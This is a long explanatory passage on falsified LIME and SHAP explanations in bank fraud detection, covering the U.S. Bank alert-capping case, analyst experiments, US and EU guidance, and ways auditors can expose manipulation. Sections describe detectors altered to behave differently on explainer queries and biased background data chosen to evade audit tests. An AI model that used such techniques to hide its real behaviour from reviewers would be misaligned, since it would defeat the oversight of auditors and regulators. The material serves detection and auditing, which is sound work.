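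U.S. Bank examined transactions but limited the number of alerts. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), a decision by the US Treasury's financial crime agency, describes software that ran 22 types of check on transactions. The bank capped the number of alerts from the six checks that produced the most. It also blocked new alerts on any account that had triggered one in the previous 90 days, however suspicious the later activity looked. When the bank reviewed its wire transfers in June 2013, the software had flagged more than 57,000 customers, and the bank had examined fewer than 100.

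The bank knew the caps were causing it to miss suspicious transactions because its staff had tested samples of transactions just below the cut-off. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (2018) states that between 25% and 80% of the tested transactions typically warranted a suspicious activity report, the form that US banks must file with the authorities. Employees asked for lower thresholds and more staff. The bank stopped the tests in April 2012 and kept the caps until 2014.

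The bank concealed this by controlling what employees wrote down. One employee left the staffing limits out of the minutes of an internal meeting, fearing that the bank's regulator would object. In 2013, a presentation that other employees prepared for the chief executive warned of "manipulation of system output" through the caps. The chief compliance officer removed the references to the caps and added positive information about the programme, according to FinCEN.

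The bank's validation of the software was no obstacle either. The regulator had criticised it in 2008 and again in 2010, when it found that the validator was not independent. After that, the employee who managed the software wrote the validation reports, and a colleague read them through and signed them. The manager told the colleague that an outside review would cost at least "tens of thousands" and that his signature would do until a regulator forced the bank to pay for one. Nobody needs to manipulate a SHAP explanation to get a model past a validator who will sign whatever he receives.

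To measure the damage, U.S. Bank later re-examined transactions from several six-month periods. The review produced more than 24,000 new alerts and 2,121 late reports, covering over $700 million in suspicious activity. Its parent company agreed to pay $528 million to settle the criminal charges, and the bank paid another $70 million in the FinCEN case.

A bank would have more reason to falsify an explanation if an outsider asked about one payment its detector had already scored. Suppose a court asks why a fraudulent order to merchant Z raised no alert, and the bank's managers had known about the exemption for months. They could no longer leave the payment out of monitoring, and its low score would already be on file. False attributions could make their negligence look like an unlucky miss, but the managers would also have to keep the court's experts away from the detector.

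The authorities' accounts of Two Sigma, TD Bank and U.S. Bank don't describe anyone altering a LIME or SHAP explanation. The three cases are a small selection from one country and didn't come from a systematic search for such manipulation, so they can't establish that it has never happened. U.S. Bank's caps also ended in 2014, two years before LIME was published, so its managers could not have altered such an explanation. Enforcement cases include only deceptions that someone discovered, and a reviewer who believed a false explanation would have no reason to report it.

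## How far analysts, auditors and regulators rely on explanations

A false explanation can hide a fraud only if it changes what its reader does. The explanation of the order to merchant Z will not mislead a reviewer who ignores it and looks at other orders from the same merchant. The direct evidence on fraud analysts comes from two experiments with the same three people. Other researchers have shown misleading explanations to students and online volunteers. The main evidence on auditors and supervisors is official guidance, which covers what they should look for but not how much weight they give an explanation in practice.

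### An experiment with three fraud analysts

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on an online retailer's fraud detector. Most of the researchers worked for Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection software. Three professional analysts who already used the system reviewed 1,300 transactions from November 2019, all with scores in the uncertain range that the retailer sends to a human. The researchers chose the sample so that half the transactions were fraudulent.

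For 200 transactions, the analysts saw only the transaction data. For another 200, they also saw the detector's score. For the remaining 900, they saw the data, the score and an explanation. LIME, Tree SHAP and TreeInterpreter (another method for tree models) each explained 300 of these. Each explanation listed the six features with the largest attributions, in red if they raised the score and in green if they lowered it.

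| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Genuine purchases rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |

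Random guesses would have been right half the time, so the analysts did little better than chance when they saw the score without an explanation. The drop from 62% to 51% was significant at the 10% level the researchers used (p = 0.08), but not at the more common 5% level. Jesus and colleagues suggest that the score may have been a poor guide because all the transactions were close to the detector's threshold.

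With explanations, accuracy was between 5.5 and 8.7 percentage points higher than with the score alone, but these gains were not statistically significant. The researchers chose the sample size to detect differences of about 15 points, so they could easily have missed a smaller real effect. The analysts decided significantly faster with any of the explanations than with the data alone.

The three methods often listed different features. On average, LIME and SHAP shared 41% of their six features, and LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%. Yet the analysts' accuracy varied by only about three points between the methods. This is some evidence that the particular features listed had little influence on the average decision. But none of the lists was designed to deceive, and all three methods were explaining the detector's real score.

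### A second experiment in more realistic conditions

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) reported a new experiment with the same retailer and analysts. The retailer's system scored purchases from 0 to 1,000. It automatically approved most purchases below 500 and declined those above 617, and analysts reviewed the ones in between.

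This time, 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, matching the actual rate among those that analysts reviewed. The analysts could approve or reject a purchase, or escalate it to a senior colleague, who might contact the customer. They saw 500 transactions in each of seven conditions. Five conditions were the same as before, and the other two used deliberately worthless explanations. One listed features picked at random, and the other listed irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the time of purchase or the last two digits of the internet address.

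Amarasinghe and colleagues also objected to accuracy as the main measure because it treats every error as equally costly. They replaced it with "percent dollar regret", the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions. With the costs they assumed, it works out as:

dollar regret = (3 × value of frauds approved + 0.8 × value of genuine purchases rejected) / (4 × value of all genuine purchases)

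A genuine purchase counts for four times its value because the customer is expected to spend three times that amount in future. Rejecting it costs 0.8 times its value because there is a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future spending. Approving a fraud costs three times its value, to cover the lost goods, card company charges and the risk of attracting more fraud. The researchers assumed that senior colleagues always decided correctly, but added ten minutes to the decision time for each escalation.

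Suppose an analyst reviews ten purchases of $100, one of which is fraudulent. The nine genuine purchases are worth $3,600 in possible revenue. If she makes one mistake, her accuracy is 90% whichever purchase she gets wrong, but approving the fraud costs the retailer $300, a dollar regret of 8.3%, while rejecting a genuine purchase costs $80, or 2.2%.

| What the analysts saw | Dollar regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Genuine purchases rejected | Average time | Escalated |
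|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 79.2 s | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 51.3 s | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 67.3 s | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 65.6 s | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 57.7 s | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 56.3 s | 1.2% |
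| With irrelevant details | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 62.2 s | 1.6% |

The score made the analysts about 28 seconds faster and significantly more accurate. About 22 of those seconds came from fewer escalations, each of which added ten minutes. Dollar regret hardly changed because the analysts missed about as many frauds as before. They rejected fewer genuine purchases, but that error costs less than a missed fraud.

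Adding an explanation to the score did not significantly change dollar regret, accuracy or the escalation rate. SHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter by about 14. The analysts nevertheless felt more certain with explanations. They were sure of their decision 12% of the time with the data alone and 24% of the time with the score, and real explanations raised this by more than another ten percentage points.

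### Why the two experiments differ

Jesus and colleagues found in 2021 that analysts were more accurate with explanations than with the score alone, but reported that the increase was not statistically significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the earlier study credited explanations with a significant increase, which overstates how much the two experiments disagree about explanations. The experiments differ more on the score itself, which lowered analysts' accuracy in the 2021 experiment and raised it in the 2024 one.

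The share of frauds affects how the conditions rank on accuracy. The analysts approved most purchases in both experiments. Approving most purchases causes many errors when half of them are fraudulent, but few when only 15% are. Approving every purchase in the second experiment would have been 85% accurate, better than the analysts in any condition. But if frauds and genuine purchases had the same average value, the dollar regret would have been about 13%, worse than the analysts'.

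If the analysts in the first experiment had made errors at the same rates but only 15% of the purchases had been fraudulent, their accuracy would have been about 77% with the data alone, 72% with the score and between 78% and 80% with explanations. The explanations would then have appeared slightly better than the data alone, instead of worse. That advantage would have disappeared on dollar regret, where, again assuming equal average values, the data alone would have scored 11.6% and the explanations between 11.5% and 12.4%.

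The score would still have looked harmful in this recalculation, so the share of frauds cannot explain the whole difference. The option to escalate may have helped, since it let analysts avoid their hardest decisions. Chance may also explain some of the difference, because the first experiment had only 200 transactions in each condition without explanations. Three analysts are also too few to show how analysts in general would respond.

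### Why explanations without a benefit could still do harm

A faithful explanation may not help an analyst much because it repeats what she already knows. If she can see that the television order is large and comes from a new device, a list that ranks those two features highest doesn't change her decision. A false list that gives most of the weight to evening shopping contradicts what she sees. Its effect depends on whether she trusts the list or her own reading of the data, and comparing honest explanations with no explanation cannot measure that effect.

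The closest test is the condition in which the explanations gave irrelevant details. Analysts caught about 30% of the frauds in that condition, compared with 49% when they saw only the data and score. Each condition contained about 75 frauds, so they missed roughly 15 more. In a single planned comparison, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1–2% of the time. But the table allows dozens of comparisons, and some will look striking by chance. The condition with irrelevant details also came last, and by then the analysts were readier to approve purchases in general. They approved 72% when they saw only the data and 86% in this condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues regard the decisions made with irrelevant details as similar to the others.

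With about 75 frauds per condition, the share caught could differ by 15 percentage points between two conditions by chance. If a false explanation had made the analysts miss one more fraud in every ten, the experiment would probably not have shown the effect. It therefore cannot rule out a modest harm or benefit.

The analysts noticed that the worthless explanations were poor. They rated the available information much lower than when they had no explanation, although the data and score were just as detailed. This suggests that a crude forgery might make an analyst suspicious. But they escalated only 1.2% of purchases with random features and 1.6% with irrelevant details, less than in any other condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues think the analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by then. If so, that habit would also protect them against a false explanation, but it would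 make them miss the warning in a faithful one.

A skilled manipulator would build a false explanation from features that analysts find relevant, such as a long purchase history or a familiar delivery address. Real explanations made the analysts more confident whether their judgments were right or wrong, and a plausible false one might do the same. Neither experiment tested this by showing analysts an explanation altered to make a fraud look legitimate.

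A false explanation also has more influence under the retailer's procedure than it would at the card company described by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, where the analyst telephones the cardholder. The retailer's analysts decided nearly all cases from what they saw on the screen. When shown a score and a SHAP explanation, for example, they passed only about one purchase in 30 to someone who might contact the customer.

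Both experiments covered only purchases that the detector had sent for review. Someone reviewing a missed fraud after a dispute has less reason than these analysts to trust a reassuring explanation, but she depends on it more if she has no other way to find out why the score was low.

### Misleading explanations shown to students and online volunteers

Other experiments have used explanations meant to mislead. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, studied a model that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. They first asked 47 law students which facts such a model should and should not use. The students most often objected to race and gender, and most often wanted the model to consider previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

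The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts that the students wanted. They also wrote three explanations of it as if-then rules, each of which matched the model's answer for 97% to 99% of defendants. In the main experiment, 41 of the students saw either the model's actual rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

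| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | included | left out | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | left out | left out | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | included | included | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | left out | included | 88% |

The students judged the same model in every row. Their written reasons showed that they had mainly looked for race and gender. They trusted the model when those features were missing from the explanation, even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The exact percentages are uncertain with only about ten students in each group, but the difference between about 10% and 88% is too large to dismiss as chance.

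An explanation can match a model's decisions without mentioning the features the model uses, because other features may carry the same information. If new devices and unfamiliar internet addresses always occur together, as in the earlier training data, a rule that mentions only the address will match every decision of a detector that uses only the device. A reader who checks the rule against the bank's records will find no errors.

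The students' task resembled a bank validator's decision to approve a model more than an analyst's decision about one payment. A validator would normally have much more information, including the detector's error rates. The students also knew in advance which features they objected to. A validator might not think to ask about merchant Z, in which case its absence from an explanation would not affect her trust in the model. The explanations described the whole model as a set of rules, so the percentages do not directly apply to LIME or SHAP attributions.

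Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six other students explore several explanations of the model, for instance by asking how it treated people of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. The group is tiny, but the result fits the idea that people are harder to mislead when they can ask their own questions than when they read one prepared explanation.

The earlier experiments on film reviews and news headlines had similar results, but their online participants were judging material outside their work and faced no consequences if they were wrong. Fraud analysts' knowledge of suspicious purchases may protect them, although the law students also knew something about bail, and 16 of the original 47 claimed in-depth knowledge of it. The evidence that false explanations can mislead is therefore fairly good for people in general, weaker for people with some expertise and missing for professional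 fraud analysts.

### What US guidance expects of validators and auditors

In April 2026, the three main US federal banking agencies replaced the model risk guidance they had followed since 2011. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also replaces a 2021 statement on models banks use to comply with anti-money-laundering law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the same changes in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

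The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models and conventional machine learning, which would include a typical fraud detector, but excludes generative AI. It is not binding, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

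Explanations have a small place in the agencies' advice on validation. A validator should examine whether a model's design makes sense, which for some models she can do by studying the underlying theory. For others, the agencies suggest that "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical. SHAP attributions could count as such a measure, but the agencies do not name LIME or SHAP in this advice, and they set no standard for how faithful an explanation must be. They also do not treat explanations as sufficient evidence that a model works.

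The guidance also recommends outcomes analysis, which compares a model's output with what later happened. For a fraud detector, this means comparing its scores with outcome labels. A false explanation cannot alter those labels, so the comparison gives a validator evidence that does not depend on what the developer tells her.

That evidence may still be too coarse to reveal merchant Z's exemption. If the gang's ten weekly orders were added to the invented count of a million payments, recall would fall from 80% to about 79.2%. A validator who looked only at the overall figure would probably mistake the drop for ordinary variation. She would have to break the results down by merchant to find the problem, and a false explanation could hide the clue that would prompt her to do so.

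The agencies also call for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get a model changed. U.S. Bank lacked this when the manager of its monitoring software wrote the validation reports for a colleague to sign. The new guidance emphasises the quality of a review more than the reviewer's position in the organisation. It does not specify whether the reviewer should recalculate the developer's explanations or may rely on the ones in the file.

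The Federal Reserve and the other agencies say internal auditors should generally assess whether validation is rigorous, not repeat it. An auditor might therefore see a SHAP chart only as part of a file that a validator has already approved. If the chart misled the validator, the auditor would have little reason to doubt it unless she asked how the bank had produced it.

Models bought from a supplier are harder to check because the supplier may keep the code, training data or method secret. The agencies still expect the bank to understand the model's design and performance, and to compare its results with real outcomes. A bank that received only scores and explanations from its supplier would not meet these expectations, even if the explanations were convincing.

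The guidance's definition of a model may also matter, because it excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. If someone wrote merchant Z's exemption as a separate rule that overrides the detector, the rule itself would probably fall outside the guidance. The agencies leave banks to choose suitable controls for such tools.

US expectations may change again. The agencies plan to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI models, according to a KPMG regulatory alert. If validators relied more on testing, as several participants in the Bank of England's roundtables wanted, a false explanation would have less influence on whether a bank approved a model.

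### Fraud detection in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes its strictest requirements for permitted systems on those it classifies as high-risk. Under point 5(b) of Annex III, these include systems that assess people's creditworthiness or give them a credit score. Leaseurope's *When is Artificial Intelligence High Risk?* (2025) notes that the point makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. A detector that only scores card payments for fraud would fall outside point 5(b) even without this exception, because it does not assess creditworthiness.

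The exception matters more for systems that do both, such as a lender's model that checks loan applications for signs of fraud and the risk of default. The European Commission's draft guidelines cover how to classify such systems. In an article on Mondaq, the law firm William Fry explains that the exception applies if fraud detection is the system's main intended purpose. Systems for detecting money laundering also normally fall outside Annex III, unless their makers also intend them to assess creditworthiness.

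According to recital 58 of the Act, credit scores are on the list because they can determine whether someone gets housing, electricity or a telephone contract, and may perpetuate discrimination. Other kinds of fraud detection can raise the same concern. The European Commission gives the example of a system that flags possible fraud in applications for sickness benefits, which is high-risk even if a human makes the final decision, because a flag can delay or stop the payment. Life and health insurance has no equivalent fraud exception, according to William Fry, so a system that sets premiums stays high-risk even if it can also help detect fraud.

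The Commission presented the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* says that even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The requirements themselves will not apply to the uses in Annex III until 2 December 2027, according to the Latvian central bank, Latvijas Banka.

The AI Act's high-risk rules would not require a LIME or SHAP explanation for an ordinary card fraud detector, and point 5(b) sets no standard for an adequate one. Data protection or payments law might still oblige a bank to account for a decision. But neither the US guidance nor the AI Act's fraud exception would support a bank that presented a SHAP chart as proof that its detector had treated a payment properly. The weight given to the chart would depend on the bank's own policies and on the person reading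 it.

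## How a false explanation can be detected

According to the false explanation of the order to merchant Z, neither the merchant nor the new device had affected the score. This explanation can hide the exemption only if the bank has no other way to find it. A reviewer can test the explanation, or ignore it and look for the fraud in the bank's scores, disputes and change records. How well a test of the explanation works depends on where someone interfered: in the displayed numbers, the background data or the detector.

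### Recalculating the attributions

The simplest test is to rerun the explanation program on a computer that the explanation's author does not control. The file on merchant Z's order lists an attribution of 0 for the merchant, but an independent SHAP calculation against the same reference payment would produce −0.335. Tree SHAP has no sampling noise when the background is fixed, so chance could not explain the difference.

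A reviewer can check a stored SHAP explanation by recomputing it under the same conditions, but any difference in those conditions could make an honest explanation look false. She needs the payment record as it stood when the detector scored it, because features such as average weekly spending change afterwards. She also needs the same detector version, background data, Tree SHAP variant and output scale. A bank that wants to check its explanations later has to store these details with them.

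She should compare the scores before she compares the attributions. If someone exempted merchant Z through a separate rule outside the detector, her calculation will give a score of 0.90, while the bank's log shows 0.04. That mismatch would lead her to the rule even if she never looked at an attribution.

LIME is harder to check by rerunning it because its attributions vary between runs. According to *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024), they can even change sign. The bank can store the random seed, the number the software uses to generate its random choices, so that a second run repeats the first exactly. Without the seed, the reviewer would have to run LIME many times and check whether the values on file fall within the usual spread.

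Recalculating an explanation exposes a forged display or a program that falsifies explanations. It does not expose a detector altered so that a sound program produces misleading explanations, because the second run would be misleading in the same way. It also does not help if the reviewer accepts biased background data. In the scenario that Laberge and colleagues studied, the auditor could reproduce the false attributions with the standard SHAP software, which made them look more credible.

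### When the supplier keeps the detector secret

A bank that buys its fraud detector may be unable to recalculate the explanations because the supplier won't release the model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cryptographic way to check LIME explanations instead. Before the first query, the supplier publishes a commitment, a string of characters that ties it to one fixed set of model parameters without revealing them. For each payment, the supplier then returns the prediction, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, a small file that lets the bank verify that the explanation was calculated correctly from the committed model without seeing the parameters.

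The supplier therefore can't score payments with one model and explain them with another. It can't choose convenient synthetic records either, because the supplier and the bank each contribute a random number to the sampling.

With standard LIME and neural networks, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to verify. With a variant of LIME that first searches for a nearby record with the opposite decision, a proof took almost five minutes to produce and 0.30 seconds to verify. At the speed of standard LIME, one machine would need 50 hours to produce proofs for the 2,000 alerts in the invented count, and the bank could verify them all in four minutes. But the models were tiny. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and the forests had five or six trees. The explanations used 300 synthetic records, whereas the LIME software uses 5,000 by default. Psychoula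 and colleagues' fraud model had 100 trees, so proofs for a realistic detector would probably take much longer to produce.

The security proof covers a dishonest supplier who knows exactly how the protocol works, but it doesn't cover how the model was trained. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a supplier could commit to a model it had already trained to produce innocent-looking explanations. The proof would then correctly certify a misleading result.

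### Testing the background data

Suppose the reviewer has to use background data that someone else supplies. Laberge and colleagues describe a statistical test of whether such data are a fair sample. In their scenario, an auditor wants to explain why a model gives two groups of people different average scores. The company gives the auditor the model's scores for everyone in both groups, but the full records of only a few hundred people. The test has three steps:

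1. The auditor runs the model on the supplied records and collects their scores.
2. She draws her own random sample of the same size from the full list of scores. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two sets by finding the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, which show the share of scores at or below each value.
3. A Wald test checks whether the average of the supplied scores is too far from the average of the full list.

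With two groups, this makes four tests. To keep the overall risk of a false accusation at 5%, the auditor rejects the data only if one of the tests gives a result that chance would produce less than 1.25% of the time. In 1,000 trials with honest samples for each model, the procedure raised a false alarm 3.8% to 5.0% of the time.

If every background payment went to the exempt merchant Z, all would score 0.04, the same as the fraudulent order, and SHAP would assign zero to every feature. An ordinary sample would average about 0.063 if 90% of payments had neither warning sign, 5% had only a new device and 5% had only a large amount. With 100 payments, the difference from 0.04 is about six standard errors, so the Wald test would easily reject the background. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would find the largest possible gap between the two sets of scores, because every background score is below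 every score in the ordinary sample.

This is easy with the invented detector because its scores show which features a payment has. In a detector with dozens of features, however, very different payments can have the same score, and the test uses only scores. The simulated company in the study knew the test and chose records whose scores looked ordinary, and the auditor consistently failed to detect the manipulation. An earlier method, which altered records without regard to how their features fit together, was consistently caught.

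Larger samples may make manipulation easier to detect. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) tested whether auditors could recognise samples that a company had manipulated to make its decisions look fair. On one dataset, some manipulated samples went undetected when they contained 10% of the records, but none did at 20%. On three other datasets, some manipulation methods went undetected. The manipulations targeted fairness measures, not SHAP attributions, so the percentages may not apply to manipulated SHAP explanations.

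All of these tests need comparison data that the suspect has not touched. Laberge and colleagues assume that the company's full list of scores is honest. If it were not, the auditor would be comparing one falsified set with another. A validator inside a bank can draw the background payments herself from the transaction database, so she has no supplied sample to test, but she still has to trust the database.

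### Testing how the detector treats synthetic transactions

A fair background doesn't help if the detector recognises the explanation program's queries. LIME and SHAP rely on artificial records, and Sarpong and Commey note that a model can hide its real behaviour by acting unusually on them. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) look for this behaviour in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*. Their auditor can send records to the model and see its decisions, but not its scores or internal workings.

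The auditor first collects realistic records of her own and obtains the model's decision on each. To judge a further record, she finds the most similar reference records, its neighbours, and compares decisions:

normality = d(other) / [d(other) + d(same)]

Here d(same) is a typical distance from the record to the neighbours that received the same decision, and d(other) is a typical distance to those that received the opposite decision. If the neighbours with the same decision are at distance 1 and the others at distance 4, normality is 4/5, or 0.8. If the distances are swapped, normality is 0.2, and the model has given the record a different decision from the records most like it.

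To test the whole model, the auditor calculates the normality of a set of real records and of the synthetic records that LIME or SHAP creates from them. She plots the cumulative distribution of the normality values for each set. Low values enlarge the area under the curve, so a model that behaves strangely on synthetic records has a larger area for those records than for real ones. She flags the model if the difference exceeds a chosen threshold.

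Carmichael and Scheirer tried this on the same data that Slack and colleagues had used, on Florida defendants, German loans and US communities, with the same alterations. The table shows the difference in area. Cells with two values give the results for altered models that used one and two substitute features.

| Dataset | LIME, unaltered | LIME, altered | SHAP, unaltered | SHAP, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
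| Florida defendants | 0.11 | 0.30, 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20, 0.25 |
| German loans | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| US communities | 0.09 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13, 0.12 |

For SHAP, any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 would have flagged every altered model and no unaltered ones. For LIME, the threshold had to lie between 0.11 and 0.12. The researchers could find these ranges because they knew which models they had altered. An auditor has to choose a threshold in advance, and a value that works for German loans may not work for card payments. Three unaltered models per method are also too few to show reliably how often the test would raise false alarms.

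A second procedure repairs individual explanations. It discards synthetic records with low normality and creates new ones until enough remain, then runs LIME or SHAP on those. Carmichael and Scheirer measured how well an explanation's ranking matched the features that the model actually used. For LIME on the Florida data, the average rank correlation was 0.31 with an unaltered model and 0.10 with the model that used two substitute features. After the repair, it returned to 0.31. For SHAP, the correlation fell from 0.29 to 0.24 and rose to 0.26 after the repair.

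The method needs little data. It worked almost as well with a tenth of the Florida records, and the detection result became steady once the auditor used more than about 1,000 synthetic records. Obtaining realistic reference records is harder, and Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that these can be expensive to collect. They also warn that queries may cost money and that sending too many at once might alert the company. They did not consider a company that manipulates explanations only occasionally.

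Rare fraud causes a problem that did not arise with their datasets. In the invented count, only 0.2% of payments raise an alert, so nearly all of a record's neighbours would usually have the decision "no alert", and a synthetic transaction with the same decision would look normal. If someone had altered the detector to give harmless answers to the explanation program, the test might miss the change. A bank's own auditor could reduce the problem by adding more alerts to the reference data and comparing ranges of scores instead of decisions. Carmichael and Scheirer suggest using ranges for models with numerical outputs, but their experiments did not involve payments.

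### More realistic queries and combined explanations

Other defences change how the explanation program creates its records, so that a detector is less likely to recognise them. Baniecki and Biecek describe a version of SHAP that draws replacement values from records near the one it is explaining, and a version of LIME that lets the user rule out certain combinations. A bank could use the LIME version to rule out payments made by presenting a card at an online-only shop. In their inventors' experiments, both versions resisted the manipulation devised by Slack and colleagues. Carmichael and Scheirer point out that the LIME version needs expert-written rules and works only with features with separate categories.

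LIME and SHAP often disagree even about a detector that has not been manipulated, which limits the value of comparing them to find false explanations. In Feedzai's first experiment, they shared only 41% of their top six features. A reviewer who treated every disagreement as suspicious would spend most of her time on false leads.

Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) had noticed that LIME and SHAP failed under different conditions, so in *SHLIME* they combine the two by multiplying each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. SHAP explanations became misleading when the altered model was still fairly poor at recognising synthetic records. LIME explanations stayed accurate until the model was better at recognising them, then failed abruptly. On the Florida data, the combined explanation stayed accurate about as long as LIME and then deteriorated more gradually.

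Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not build a model to mislead the combined method or check whether the method explains ordinary models well. There is reason to doubt that it does. They describe SHAP values as lying between 0 and 1, but SHAP values can be negative, and multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive one. The table applies the method to the fraudulent order to merchant Z, using the equal-weight fit in place of LIME.

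| | SHAP | Equal-weight fit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| New device | 0.150 | 0.200 | 0.030 |
| Large amount | 0.175 | 0.225 | 0.039 |
| Merchant Z | −0.335 | −0.285 | 0.095 |

Both methods correctly show that the merchant lowered the score, but in the product the merchant looks like the strongest reason for suspicion. A reviewer would notice the merchant but misunderstand its effect. She also could no longer use the sum rule as a check, because the products don't add up to the difference in scores.

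Most of this evidence comes from defenders testing manipulations that already existed. Carmichael and Scheirer, for example, tested their defence on altered models that Slack and colleagues had built earlier. The background-data test, however, failed against an opponent who knew about it. Testing against an informed opponent is more informative, because a developer at the bank would probably know which checks his colleagues run. In 2023, Baniecki and Biecek also found no clear defence against backdoors, the type of attack that Noppel and colleagues used to disguise malware.

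### How much an outsider can find out

A cardholder or merchant who receives an explanation from a bank lacks the access these tests require. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares this person to a guest whom a nightclub bouncer turns away, blaming his white shoes. The guest can check that his shoes are white and that he is outside, but not that the shoes were the reason. To find out that the bouncer lied, he would have to see him admit someone else in white shoes.

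"Remote Explainability Faces the Bouncer Problem" proves that an outsider can never detect a false explanation by examining it alone, because an honest model could have given the same decision for the stated reason. The outsider needs an "incoherent pair", meaning two people who match on every feature the provider admits to using but receive different decisions.

To see how hard such pairs are to find, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on the German loan data and treated four features as secret: employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner. They then replaced applicants' values for these features with other applicants' values. Replacing all four changed the decision in 4.25% of cases, and replacing only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%. They calculated that a user would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident of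 finding a contradiction if there was one. The average rates alone imply fewer, about 106 and 1,700, but even 106 pairs are far more than a cardholder could test.

Baniecki and Biecek describe the number of queries as "impractically large", and the provider can also limit how many a user sends. Pooling results doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) prove lower limits on the number of queries that a group of users or an outside auditor needs to check explanations for consistency. With many features, that number can be enormous. The number also depends heavily on how local the explanations are. If each one applies only to a small group of very similar payments, two customers will rarely receive explanations that could contradict each other.

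These results do not apply to a bank's own reviewer, because she has millions of scored payments on file and can search them for a contradiction without querying the detector.

### Matching real payments

The reviewer can search the log for large orders from new devices at other merchants. In the invented bank, these orders all scored 0.90, so any of them forms an incoherent pair with the order at merchant Z, which scored 0.04.

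She could also change only the merchant in the disputed order and score it again. The new record would match the original in every other respect, but it would be artificial, and an altered detector might treat it differently from a real one. The logged payments avoid this problem because the detector scored them as real transactions, before anyone knew they would become evidence.

She has to compare risky payments, because the exemption barely changes the score of an ordinary purchase. But she doesn't need to suspect merchant Z in advance. If she searched the invented bank's log for every large order that came from a new device and scored below the threshold, she would find only orders to that merchant.

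In a real search, two payments would seldom match on dozens of features, so she would have to compare groups of close matches. Some low scores would have legitimate reasons, such as a customer's regular purchases from the same shop or a merchant's long record without fraud. A gap between 0.04 and 0.90 would still stand out, but an exemption that lowered scores from 0.55 to 0.45 might not, even though it would be enough to keep a payment below the threshold of 0.5.

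### Disputes and random reviews

Outcome labels provide evidence even if the detector, the explanation program and the background data are all compromised. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) reports that an auditor can use a private, labelled reference dataset to detect a manipulated model, and argues that this trusted data need not match the audited data perfectly. The research concerns fairness, but a bank's dispute records could serve the same purpose in fraud detection, provided the people who build the detector can't edit them.

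Suppose merchant Z receives 1,000 genuine payments a week, and the gang adds its ten fraudulent orders. At the rates in the invented count, a merchant of that size would normally have about 0.15 disputes a week over frauds the detector missed, or one every six or seven weeks. Merchant Z would have seven or eight a week. If a bank had 10,000 merchants of this size, about 100 would have two or more such disputes in an ordinary week by chance, but practically none would have seven. The bank could set its alarm at five disputes a week and investigate merchant Z immediately.

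Extra disputes are much harder to detect at a large merchant. If Z were an online marketplace with a million payments a week, the bank would expect 150 disputes a week, give or take about 12. Seven or eight more would fall within the normal variation, and it would take about 24 weeks for the total to rise three standard deviations above the expected level. The bank could find the problem sooner by counting disputes separately for large orders from new devices.

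Random reviews can start before anyone complains, but the reviewer usually has to contact the cardholder to learn whether a payment was genuine. A small random sample of all payments will seldom contain a missed fraud, but a sample from one merchant can have a better chance. A reviewer who checked 100 of merchant Z's 1,010 weekly payments at random would have about a 65% chance of including at least one of the gang's orders.

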